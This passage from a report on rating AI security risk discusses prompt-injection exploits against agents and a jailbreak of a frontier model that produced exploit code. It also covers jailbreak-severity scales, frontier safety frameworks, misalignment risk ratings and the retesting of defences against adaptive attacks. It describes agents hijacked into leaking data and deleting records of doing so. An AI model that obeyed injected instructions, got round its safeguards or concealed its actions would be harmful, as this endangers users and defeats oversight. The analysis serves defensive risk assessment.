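A company could still adapt the table for its agents by keeping its own list of confirmed attacks and replacing "fix" with "fix, restrict or switch off". The email assistant in Report B sent a private attachment to a stranger in 60 of 200 tries. Anyone can email it, an attacker can automate the emails, and the attacker gets some of the data but not full control. The company would therefore have 14 days to act, or three once criminals were known to be using the attack. If the company limited the assistant to internal email in the meantime, the deadlines would become 60 and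 14 days. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that taking a system off the internet can likewise change its deadline under CISA's directive.

When an attack is unreliable, the company should answer the question about control by judging the chance of success across a realistic campaign. CERT/CC counts an exploit as partial if it offers only an "importantly low" chance of total control. An injection that takes over an agent once in 200 tries might therefore count as partial, which understates the risk if the attacker can send 10,000 emails.

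### Buyers who want one number

Decision tables and separate axes take more effort to read than a single score, and buyers have good reasons to want a score. Someone comparing 40 products needs a shortlist, and a manager may want one threshold for the whole company. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) says the grades from its RiskRubric have been useful in procurement. RiskRubric rates AI models on transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation, then combines the six ratings into a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. Neelou and colleagues also advertise the AIRQ score as "a single number for precise ranking".

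If a grade is the plain average of scores on several axes, a serious exploit may not change it. Suppose a model scores 90 on five axes and 70 on security. Its average is 86.7, a B if B means 80 to 89. If a serious exploit then cuts the security score to 40, the average falls to 81.7 and the model keeps its B.

AIRQ's composite loses information in the same way. An agent with OpenClaw's attack surface of 8.58, a blast radius of 9.63 and a defence score of 2 would score 5.28, the same as ChatGPT Agent. The first agent would be highly exposed, poorly defended and able to do enormous damage, while ChatGPT Agent has moderate exposure and fairly good controls. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that the score and the quadrant don't always agree, and suggest comparing agents within the same class and quadrant, which would rule out comparing OpenClaw with Claude. But a ranking that is reliable only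 within small groups isn't much use for a shortlist that spans several, and an exploit can move an agent from one group to another.

A single output does less harm if it is a decision rather than a score. "Approved", "approved without access to customer data" and "not approved" fit on a dashboard as easily as 5.28, and a buyer can see from the table behind them which answer would have to change to get a different decision. Companies would need different tables, because a bank and a games studio can reasonably make different decisions about the same agent. The publisher of a rating can't make those decisions for them, but it can supply the inputs by printing the separate axis scores and an evidence label next to any composite score.

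## Rating a frontier model after a jailbreak

The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, rate the risks of their own models. They explain their methods in documents called frontier safety frameworks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one.

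The frameworks cover severe harms, such as major cyberattacks and biological weapons. In these cases, the attacker is usually the user, who writes a jailbreak to get help that the developer meant to block.

### Credit for safeguards

A developer first tests what its model could do for an attacker without safeguards, and uses the result to set the level of concern. It then credits safeguards with reducing the risk. These include training the model to refuse, checking who has access, and running classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. A jailbreak is evidence that the safeguards reduce the risk less than the developer assumed.

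In simplified form,

remaining risk = risk without safeguards × share of harmful use that the safeguards miss

The table applies this to two invented models, with risk in arbitrary units.

| Model | Risk without safeguards | Share missed | Remaining risk | If a jailbreak raises the share missed to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very capable, well guarded | 100 | 2% | 2 | 10 |
| Much less capable, unguarded | 2 | 100% | 2 | Does not apply |

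Both models start with the same low rating, but a jailbreak can raise only the first model's rating. Raters therefore need to know why a rating is low.

METR raised this issue about misalignment, a different risk in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It argued separately that Anthropic's models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably catch much of the harm. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or the alignment training were good. METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a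 higher risk. If METR is right, a failed safeguard should barely change this rating, but a more capable model could change it a lot, so the rating shouldn't carry over from one model to the next.

Neither term in the formula is easy to measure. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) points out that a capability test identifies a hazard and gives some indication of how often it might occur, but treats the analysis of consequences as a separate part of risk assessment. For the share missed, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons, which in November 2026 was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are a useful start, but a real attacker can try more than once.

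A jailbreak rarely removes all of the credit a rating gives for safeguards, because safeguards that fail can still slow attackers down and make the answers they get less useful. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge to an early version of its classifiers, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight, and they needed an average of about 50 hours each. Their answers averaged 4.8 points for detail across the eight questions, compared with 7.0 for a model without safeguards. Part of that gap arose because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed.

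### What developers must do when safeguards fail

In the same 2025 report, Anthropic planned to respond to a jailbreak by adjusting its classifiers, which it could often do within 1 to 10 days, or by developing new defences for a fundamental weakness, which might take weeks or months. The choice would depend on how widely known the jailbreak was, how well it worked, what a fix would cost and how much the fix would inconvenience legitimate users. Anthropic has revised its framework several times since, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2025, an internal group judges whether safeguards are sufficient and can recommend stronger ones or a more limited release.

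The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, is more explicit about re-rating. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise safeguards that can withstand jailbreaking. They must update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risks. If the risks are no longer acceptable, they must act, for example by adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model. However, each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

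Company frameworks leave a lot of room for judgement after a jailbreak. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that they have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority. Without a threshold, a developer and a government can agree that a jailbreak works and still disagree about whether it should change anything, as happened in June 2026.

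### The Fable 5 case

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work under the Project Glasswing programme. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had much stronger safeguards, and the case for releasing it depended heavily on the judgement that they reduced the risk.

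Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. US officials learned of the report, and on 12 June the government imposed export controls on both models. DW reports that the controls barred access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says this was the first time the government had used such powers to restrict an AI model.

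On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had confirmed the change.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that researchers from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic doesn't claim that in its statement. A rating that uses the figure should therefore treat it as the developer's own claim. The figure also covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence about others.

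The new classifier wrongly flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

### What the government and Anthropic disagreed about

The government worried that the jailbreak gave people offensive capabilities. CNAS reports that the researchers had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. It also reports that officials described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner", and that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic described the jailbreak as potential and narrow, and said at first that it had received only verbal evidence.

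Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and found that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers no capability that they couldn't already get from other models.

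Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, largely supported Anthropic in an assessment quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic chose to show her the White House's report on the jailbreak, though she said Anthropic wasn't paying her. She judged that the requests were defensive and that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. The extra false alarms from the new classifier are consistent with that.

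Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the harm from this particular jailbreak, but Anthropic gives no success rates and doesn't say whether the weaker models got hints about where to look. Hints matter because a flaw is much easier to find once someone has pointed to the right file.

But the comparison doesn't fully resolve the government's concern. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials could reasonably ask whether someone who got past the safeguards once might do so again and reach those abilities.

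Anthropic responds that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones, and that the Amazon researchers got only into this margin. The more often people get into the margin of models whose core protections are sound, the less this should worry a rater. Suppose a rater initially sees a 20% chance that a serious jailbreak is within reach, and that researchers would find a minor jailbreak in 90% of models with such a weakness and 70% of those without. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.70, or about 1.3, so finding a minor jailbreak raises the 20% only to about 24%.

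Other evidence bears more directly on the core protections. According to CNAS, Anthropic itself reported at launch that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. On 30 June, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that less than $300 was enough to break either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. The test came too late for the June decision, but evidence of this kind could have settled much of the argument.

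Lifting the controls didn't settle how serious the jailbreak was. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He may have accepted that the jailbreak was minor, or thought it was serious but been satisfied with the fix.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

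After the controls ended, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for such disputes, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with its Glasswing partners. The levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the last.

A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes.

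| Axis | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public, or just as easy to find |

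Capability gain is about expertise in hacking, and ease of weaponisation is about expertise in using language models, so a jailbreak could help only novice hackers and still be very easy to use.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the rater adds the four scores and looks up the level. The rater can then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output is dangerous enough by itself, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with another open finding.

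*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's example ratings: CJS-4 for a publicly shared prompt that disables the safeguards across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 for a jailbreak that produces an SQL injection example like those in common tutorials.

The Amazon jailbreak would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison is right. If a government expert instead thought it saved attackers even a little effort, the gain would be above zero and the other three scores would count in full. The scale therefore narrows the disagreement to one fairly specific question, which somebody can test by giving the same tasks to other models.

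Allowing raters only to raise the result is cautious, since a developer can't lower an inconvenient score at the end. But a developer can still get a lower level by scoring the axes leniently, especially by setting the gain to zero. If honest raters make errors in both directions but can correct only the scores that are too low, the final levels will also tend to be too high.

### When adding the scores makes sense

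Adding ranked categories is usually hard to defend, as the argument over CVSS showed. CJS has a better excuse than most scales because its levels are supposed to be exponential. The extra harm from a jailbreak is roughly a product:

added harm = harm per successful use × number of tasks it works on × chance that an attacker gets it working × number of attackers who have it

These four terms correspond fairly closely to the four axes. Let G, B, W and D be the scores for gain, breadth, weaponisation and discoverability, and suppose that one more point on any axis multiplies the harm by the same number k. Then, for some constant c,

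added harm = c × k^G × k^B × k^W × k^D = c × k^(G + B + W + D)

Taking logarithms gives

log(added harm) = log c + (G + B + W + D) × log k

A rater can then rank jailbreaks by harm using only the sum. If k is 2 and each level covers two points, each level is four times as serious as the one below, which fits Anthropic's "several times".

The zero-gain rule also fits this reasoning. If a jailbreak adds nothing to what an attacker could already do, the product is zero, however public and easy to use the jailbreak is. Zero has no logarithm, so no finite sum can represent it, and the scale needs a separate rule.

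The argument fails if points on different axes are worth different amounts. The table compares two invented jailbreaks with the same sum.

| Jailbreak | G | B | W | D | Sum | Harm if every point doubles it | Harm if a point of gain multiplies it by 5 and other points double it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that greatly helps experts, on a few tasks | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 128 | 5,000 |
| One that slightly helps novices, on more tasks | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 128 | 320 |

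In the last column, the first jailbreak is almost 16 times as harmful as the second, but both would get the same level.

Anthropic's draft does little to rule this out. It describes the scores in words and doesn't tie a point to any fixed multiple of tasks, hours or attackers. Discoverability scores are especially hard to interpret because a zero can mean either that the technique takes months to find or that the person who found it is keeping it secret. The months of work would slow every attacker, but a secret can get out in an afternoon and move the score from the lowest to the highest.

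Some evidence could also count twice. If a jailbroken model gives mostly wrong answers, the capability gain is lower because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the right ones. The attacker may also have to retry many times, which lowers the score for ease of weaponisation.

Anthropic could repair part of this by defining the steps as rough multiples. Breadth could go up a point when a jailbreak works on ten times as many tasks, and ease of weaponisation when it takes a tenth of the skilled hours. Capability gain would be harder to define this way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes an exercise in which nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help attackers in one scenario. After two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between, their confidence still differed greatly. If specialists can't agree on how much AI helps, every point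 of gain is unlikely to multiply harm by the same amount.

### The same behaviour at two dates

CJS measures gain relative to the tools attackers have on the day of the rating. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software, which let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell before the flaw was public, the capability gain would have been large, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool could have found it then. A jailbreak that worked only on this flaw would score zero for breadth, which would lower the total score. But the final rating could still be high, because Anthropic counts a novel critical flaw in widely deployed software as a reason to raise the level.

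If someone gets a model to find Log4Shell today, the model's behaviour is the same, but every scanner can already detect the flaw, so an attacker no longer needs the jailbreak. The gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0, although the flaw is just as serious and still has the maximum CVSS score of 10.0.

This comparison is the right one for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. Blocking a jailbreak that offers nothing new achieves little and may hinder defenders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly expects in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that some capabilities that look advanced today will become routine defensive practice. A CJS level should therefore be recorded with its date and the tools used for comparison, so that a later rater can tell whether it is out of date.

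Comparing a jailbroken model with the best existing tool works less well for judging how dangerous frontier models have become. Suppose each of five successive models makes a jailbroken attacker 30% more effective than the best tool already available. Each jailbreak looks like a modest gain, but attackers with the fifth model are 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, times as effective as they were at the start. Other companies' models also count as existing tools, so one developer's weak safeguards can lower the rating of a jailbreak of another's model.

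Anthropic avoided this problem in its 2025 safeguards report by measuring harm against the tools that attackers would have had in 2023. A fixed baseline like this measures AI's total contribution to harm, while updating the baseline over time isolates what a single jailbreak adds. A developer could publish both measurements, using the updated baseline to decide what to fix and the 2023-style baseline to rate the model.

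### What CJS leaves out

Resilient Cyber's main criticism is that CJS ignores where people use the model. A jailbroken customer service chatbot is a very different problem from a jailbroken agent that can change a company's live systems, but CJS gives the same technique the same level in both cases.

The zero-gain rule makes this worse for companies. Suppose a jailbreak gets an agent to delete a database, using commands that any programmer knows. The attacker has learned nothing new, so the gain on the CJS scale would probably be zero. But the agent has the company's password, which the attacker's other tools lack. CJS is designed to measure what a jailbreak adds to attackers' abilities in general, which makes sense for a model developer or a government to rate. A company using an agent still has to rate the agent's access separately, even if the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

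CNAS proposes four different axes: how many requests the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the results are, how many people can obtain or reproduce it, and whether it works in a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended agent task. The last axis, which CJS lacks, captures some of the missing context, because a jailbreak that keeps working through a long agent task can do more than produce harmful text. But it doesn't cover what a particular agent can access.

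### Who owns the scale

The developers drafting CJS also sell the models it would rate. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining their own vulnerability scores, and would prefer a body such as OWASP or the Cloud Security Alliance to take over. The concern is strongest for capability gain. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic chose the comparison models, ran the tests and reported no gain. It may well have been right, but it had a commercial interest in that result because its most important product was off the market at the time.

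Developers also influence which findings get rated. In a separate incident just after the launch, a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the researcher had not bypassed its classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* complains that researchers often need personal contacts to reach the right team at a developer. It also notes that Anthropic has an open reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks but a much more restrictive one for chemical, biological and nuclear topics, and suggests that outside pressure explains this difference better than the severity of the risk does.

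CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency collect new jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models from across the industry and judge their severity. People who don't sell a model would then make the decisive comparison. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal from November, goes further and would have government agencies set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards required at each level.

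Governments aren't neutral either, and in June US officials acted against Fable 5 within days of its release without a published scale. It would probably be best for an outside body to run the comparison and publish which models it tested, the number of attempts and the success rates, even if developers write the first draft of the rubric. A developer could then dispute the result by pointing to a particular test.

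Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, had since proposed another system, a CVSS-style one that grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Those criteria overlap heavily with CJS, and Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, along with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A shared scale would reduce the risk that every developer invents its own, which Resilient Cyber considers the worst outcome, but it would still belong to the companies whose models it rates.

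## Lowering a rating and checking that it works

After an exploit raises an agent's rating, the vendor usually fixes something, and the rater has to decide whether to lower the rating again. AIRQ gives little help with this. Adversa AI writes that evidence penalties only increase a score, and its definitions of the evidence tiers don't mention whether the vendor has since fixed the flaw. In their study of agent skills, Pandey and colleagues also make it harder for a rating to fall than to rise. A skill's verdict normally changes automatically if a rescan makes it look worse, but a person has to review the change first if the rescan makes it look better.

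### The case for one-way updating, and its cost

Wrongly lowering a rating usually does more harm than wrongly leaving it high. Suppose that leaving a harmless skill flagged costs its users 1 unit of lost usefulness, and clearing a harmful one costs them 20. If p is the chance that the skill is harmful, clearing it makes sense only if

20 × p < 1 × (1 − p)

So p must be below 1/21, or about 4.8%. Vendors also want lower ratings and will argue for them, while few people have as much reason to argue for higher ones. A rater therefore has good reason to ask for stronger evidence to lower a rating than to raise it.

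But that is an argument for a high standard of evidence, and AIRQ's penalties have no standard that a vendor could meet. If ratings can only rise, random errors also push them steadily upward. Pandey and colleagues found that about 98% of benign verdicts stayed benign on a rescan. Suppose the scanner wrongly flagged a random 2% of harmless skills every month and nobody reviewed whether ratings should come down. After a year, it would have flagged about 22% of them at least once (1 − 0.98¹²). The real figure would probably be lower, because the scanner would tend to flag the same borderline skills repeatedly.

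Scores that only rise also stop distinguishing between systems. A vendor that has fixed every reported flaw has the same penalties as one that has fixed none, so it gets no reward for fixing them.

A rating based on repeated measurement avoids this. Hofer, Fischer and Baader, in *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, describe one from the security company Snyk. They run each model as an agent in simulated workplaces, where an automated attacker revises its attacks after each failure. For each attacker goal, such as stealing a password, the score is

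risk = 1000 × min(2.5 × attack success rate, 1) × impact / 9

If a fix reduces the success rate from 30% to 10% for a goal with an impact of 6 on a scale of 0 to 9, the risk falls from 500 to 167. Reducing the success rate from 90% to 50% doesn't change the risk, because the formula treats any rate of 40% or more as the worst case. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 had an overall score of 221 and its newer GPT-5.6 Terra had 83.

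### What should justify a decrease

| What happened | Reasonable change to the rating |
|---|---|
| The original finding turned out to be wrong | Remove everything it added |
| The vendor removed the capability that the attack used | Recalculate the starting rating |
| The vendor blocked the whole class of attack | Remove the penalty after a successful retest |
| The vendor blocked one prompt | None |
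| Nobody has reported anything new for months | None, unless there is a record of serious testing |

Some findings are mistaken. The lead reviewer in the skills study rejected two plausible reports of missed threats. In one, a supposed device fingerprint was a randomly generated identifier. In the other, a script gave itself administrator access that it already had.

Removing a capability is the most reliable fix because it doesn't depend on the model resisting manipulation. If OpenAI removed every default channel through which ChatGPT Agent can send data out, the agent would no longer have the lethal trifecta. AIRQ's floor of 4.80 would not apply, and the attack surface score would fall to 3.80 or lower.

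A fix can block a whole class of attack if it works without recognising the attack. One example is the output filter in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, which checked the model's responses rather than the prompts and leaked nothing. But a filter that stops secrets from leaking doesn't stop an agent from deleting files, so a rater should remove only the penalties for the harm that the filter prevents.

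Blocking one prompt leaves the weakness in place, and an attacker may only have to reword the prompt. Many fixes do more than block one prompt but don't remove the weakness. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, for example, covers a technique rather than a single wording.

### Designing the retest

A retest should begin by repeating the original attack on both the old build and the new one. Testing the old build confirms that the testers can still reproduce the attack. If the attack used to work 30% of the time, ten failures in a row on the new build would be unlikely without a real change (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8%). If it worked only once in 200 tries, 100 failures in a row would happen about 61% of the time even if the vendor had changed nothing. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping such replays and running them before every release, so that a later update doesn't reintroduce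 an old vulnerability.

The testers then need to try new variants, because a defence that stops known attacks can still fail against new ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed attacks with attacks revised after each failure, using the most successful attack of each kind against each defence. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the revised ones. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks failed up to half the time against revised ones.

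*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) usefully describes what the testers should know. Its attacker knows how the defence works, including its prompts and decision rules, but can't see the model's internal weights. The attacker gets feedback from the defence or the agent and develops attacks separately for each defence. Real attackers may know less at first, but a fix that depends on secrecy can fail as soon as someone publishes the details. *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends including human attackers too, because people regularly find attacks that automated methods miss.

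Testers should record what the agent did as well as whether the attack succeeded. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the agent's worst action on a scale from L0 to L6. At L0 the agent does only what its user asked. At L1 it tries to carry out the attacker's instruction, but a defence has removed the tool it needs. At L6 it sends data to an outsider and then deletes the record of doing so. Both L0 and L1 would count as failed attacks in an ordinary success rate, but an agent at L1 has still been hijacked and would become dangerous if someone restored the tool.

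The retest should also include ordinary tasks, because users would probably switch off a defence that often blocks legitimate work. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that most published evaluations don't report false alarms, and that a defence that stops 95% of attacks is impractical if it also blocks 40% of legitimate actions.

*SoK* (2026) advises testers to reset the agent between trials and to keep the scoring instructions separate from the agent's own. Without a reset, text planted in the agent's memory during one trial could affect the next.

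### What zero successes prove

Suppose the testers make 100 attempts on the new build and all of them fail. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is called the rule of three.

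| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 140 | 2.1% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% |

Even after 100 failures, the true success rate could be at the upper bound of 3%, which would give an attacker a 95% chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts.

The third row is the skills study's 2.1% bound on missed threats. There, each "attempt" was a benign skill that reviewers read in full.

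Neither bound applies to an attacker who adapts. The rule of three holds only if future attempts resemble the ones already made, and a capable attacker looks for something the testers didn't try. The 140 skills were a random sample of those in the study, so they don't represent a new skill written to fool the scanner. The 15,000 attacks on the output filter are stronger evidence because an adaptive program generated them, but they were related attempts by one program, so the 0.02% bound is too optimistic even for that attacker.

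Hofer and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound on a model's risk, because a stronger attacker or a larger budget could find more. They plan to strengthen their attacker as models improve, since otherwise success rates would approach zero and the scores would no longer distinguish between models. A model's score could then rise without any change to the model, so raters should record the test version with each result.

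### How old evidence should lose weight

Insurers usually stop counting old claims, typically after three years in US workers' compensation. A more gradual method gives each observation less weight as it ages. The table shows this for two test records, halving the weight every four months and using the 5% class rate and credibility weight from the earlier example.

| Age of the tests | Weight | Estimate after 60 successes in 200 | Estimate after 0 successes in 50 |
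|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1 | 27.7% | 1.4% |
| 4 months | 1/2 | 25.8% | 2.2% |
| 12 months | 1/8 | 18.9% | 3.8% |
| 24 months | 1/64 | 8.4% | 4.8% |

Without new tests, both estimates move towards the class rate over time. A bad record therefore improves, while a good one worsens because an old clean test becomes weaker evidence about the current product.

Three years is far too long for AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance, argues that models built on past losses will always lag behind. It says that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, and that new uses and vulnerabilities appear on a similar timescale.

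However, discounting evidence by age doesn't suit software very well either. A driver may become more careful over the years, but an unfixed flaw stays the same while more people learn about it. It seems better to reduce a test's weight only when the vendor changes the parts it covered, such as the model or the tools. Vendors can update hosted agents without notice, so raters often can't see these changes. An expiry date is then a reasonable substitute. Adversa AI considers quarterly reassessment the minimum for accuracy.

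### Comparing ratings with later attacks

To test whether a rating predicts attacks, you have to fix the scores on one date and count the attacks that follow. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) did this for software flaws in *Ties at the Top*. They reconstructed each flaw's CVSS and EPSS scores as they stood 30 days after publication and left out any flaw already on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. They then counted how many of the flaws CISA added to the list in the next 180 days were in the top 5% on each score. The last column shows how many to expect in a random 5%.

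| Flaws published | Number of flaws | Later listed by CISA | In the CVSS top 5% | In the EPSS top 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 38,368 | 40 | 5 | 16 | 2 |
| January to March 2026 | 15,141 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |

EPSS did much better in the first period, but the second has too few cases to show whether EPSS or CVSS did better. The CVSS results also depend heavily on how ties are broken, because so many flaws share a score of 9.8. In the 2025 group, a tie-breaking rule filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places in the CVSS top 5%. Depending on which tied flaws were chosen, the top 5% could have included anywhere from 3 to 9 of the 40.

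The scores used in the test have to date from before the attacks. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) reports that 22.4% of the exploited flaws it studied had no EPSS score until after their exploitation was known. An AI rating that already includes penalties for exploits has the same problem, because it will be higher for agents that have been attacked. A fair test would use the starting rating, or a rating based only on evidence available on the chosen date.

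Insurers and rating companies have made similar comparisons for whole organisations. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (Hanad, Acheli and colleagues, 2026) quotes figures from two vendors. Bitsight says companies in its lowest range are five times as likely to have a publicly disclosed breach as those in its highest, and SecurityScorecard says companies with an F are 13.8 times as likely to have a breach as those with an A. Both vendors sell the ratings, so independent checks are more valuable. According to Carrier Management (2024), the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re compared Bitsight's data with insurance claims and found that insurers could reduce their loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) by up to 16% if they dropped the riskiest organisations.

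Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) is the closest parallel to a capability checklist. It compares companies' answers to a security questionnaire with their later insurance claims or incidents. Companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious cyber incident. This is only a correlation, and companies that rehearse are probably more careful in other ways too, but it shows that some checklist answers are related to real losses.

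The choice of outcome also matters, because a rating that predicts one kind of attack may do poorly on another. Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025), in *Scoring the Unscorables*, predicted data breaches from the technologies visible on companies' websites. When they checked the predictions against several sets of incidents, they found that ransomware victims differed in important ways from other victims.

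### The missing test for AI agents

No published study appears to have compared ratings of AI agents with later incidents, insurance claims or independently measured attack success. Adversa AI's validation compares factors within AIRQ, for example by checking that a level 4 factor with a known flaw scores higher than one without. This shows that the formula works as designed, but not that it predicts these outcomes.

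Incident records are still too limited to do much better. Trout and colleagues estimate that reported AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, but warn that the data is too noisy and covers too short a period for strong conclusions. Any one rating would also have few cases to test it against. Suppose attackers compromised five of AIRQ's 100 agents in a year. If each compromised agent were paired with each untouched one, the compromised agent might have the higher score in 70% of pairs, while random scores would average 50%. With only five cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 44% to 96%, so the result could easily be chance.

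Measuring attack success would give an answer sooner. A research team could choose 30 agents with a wide range of AIRQ scores, attack each with the same effort, and see whether the agents with higher scores failed more often. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use such test results as "quasi-actuarial data" when they set prices. Snyk's scores can't serve as this test because Snyk tested models in its own simulated workplaces, not the finished products that AIRQ rates.

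Calibration is a stricter test than ranking. If a rater gives 50 agents a 10% chance of compromise within a year, attackers should compromise about five of them. This test doesn't apply to AIRQ and AIVSS scores because they aren't probabilities.

### Agreement between raters, and the choice of weights

One check that doesn't need incident data is whether different raters reach the same result. This was already a problem for people using CVSS, and automated scanners disagree even more. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 agent skills. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by just one scanner. Much of this is because the scanners look for different things, a difference that a rater would hide by averaging their results. For example, one searches for known malware in the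 files, while another examines what the instructions would let an agent do.

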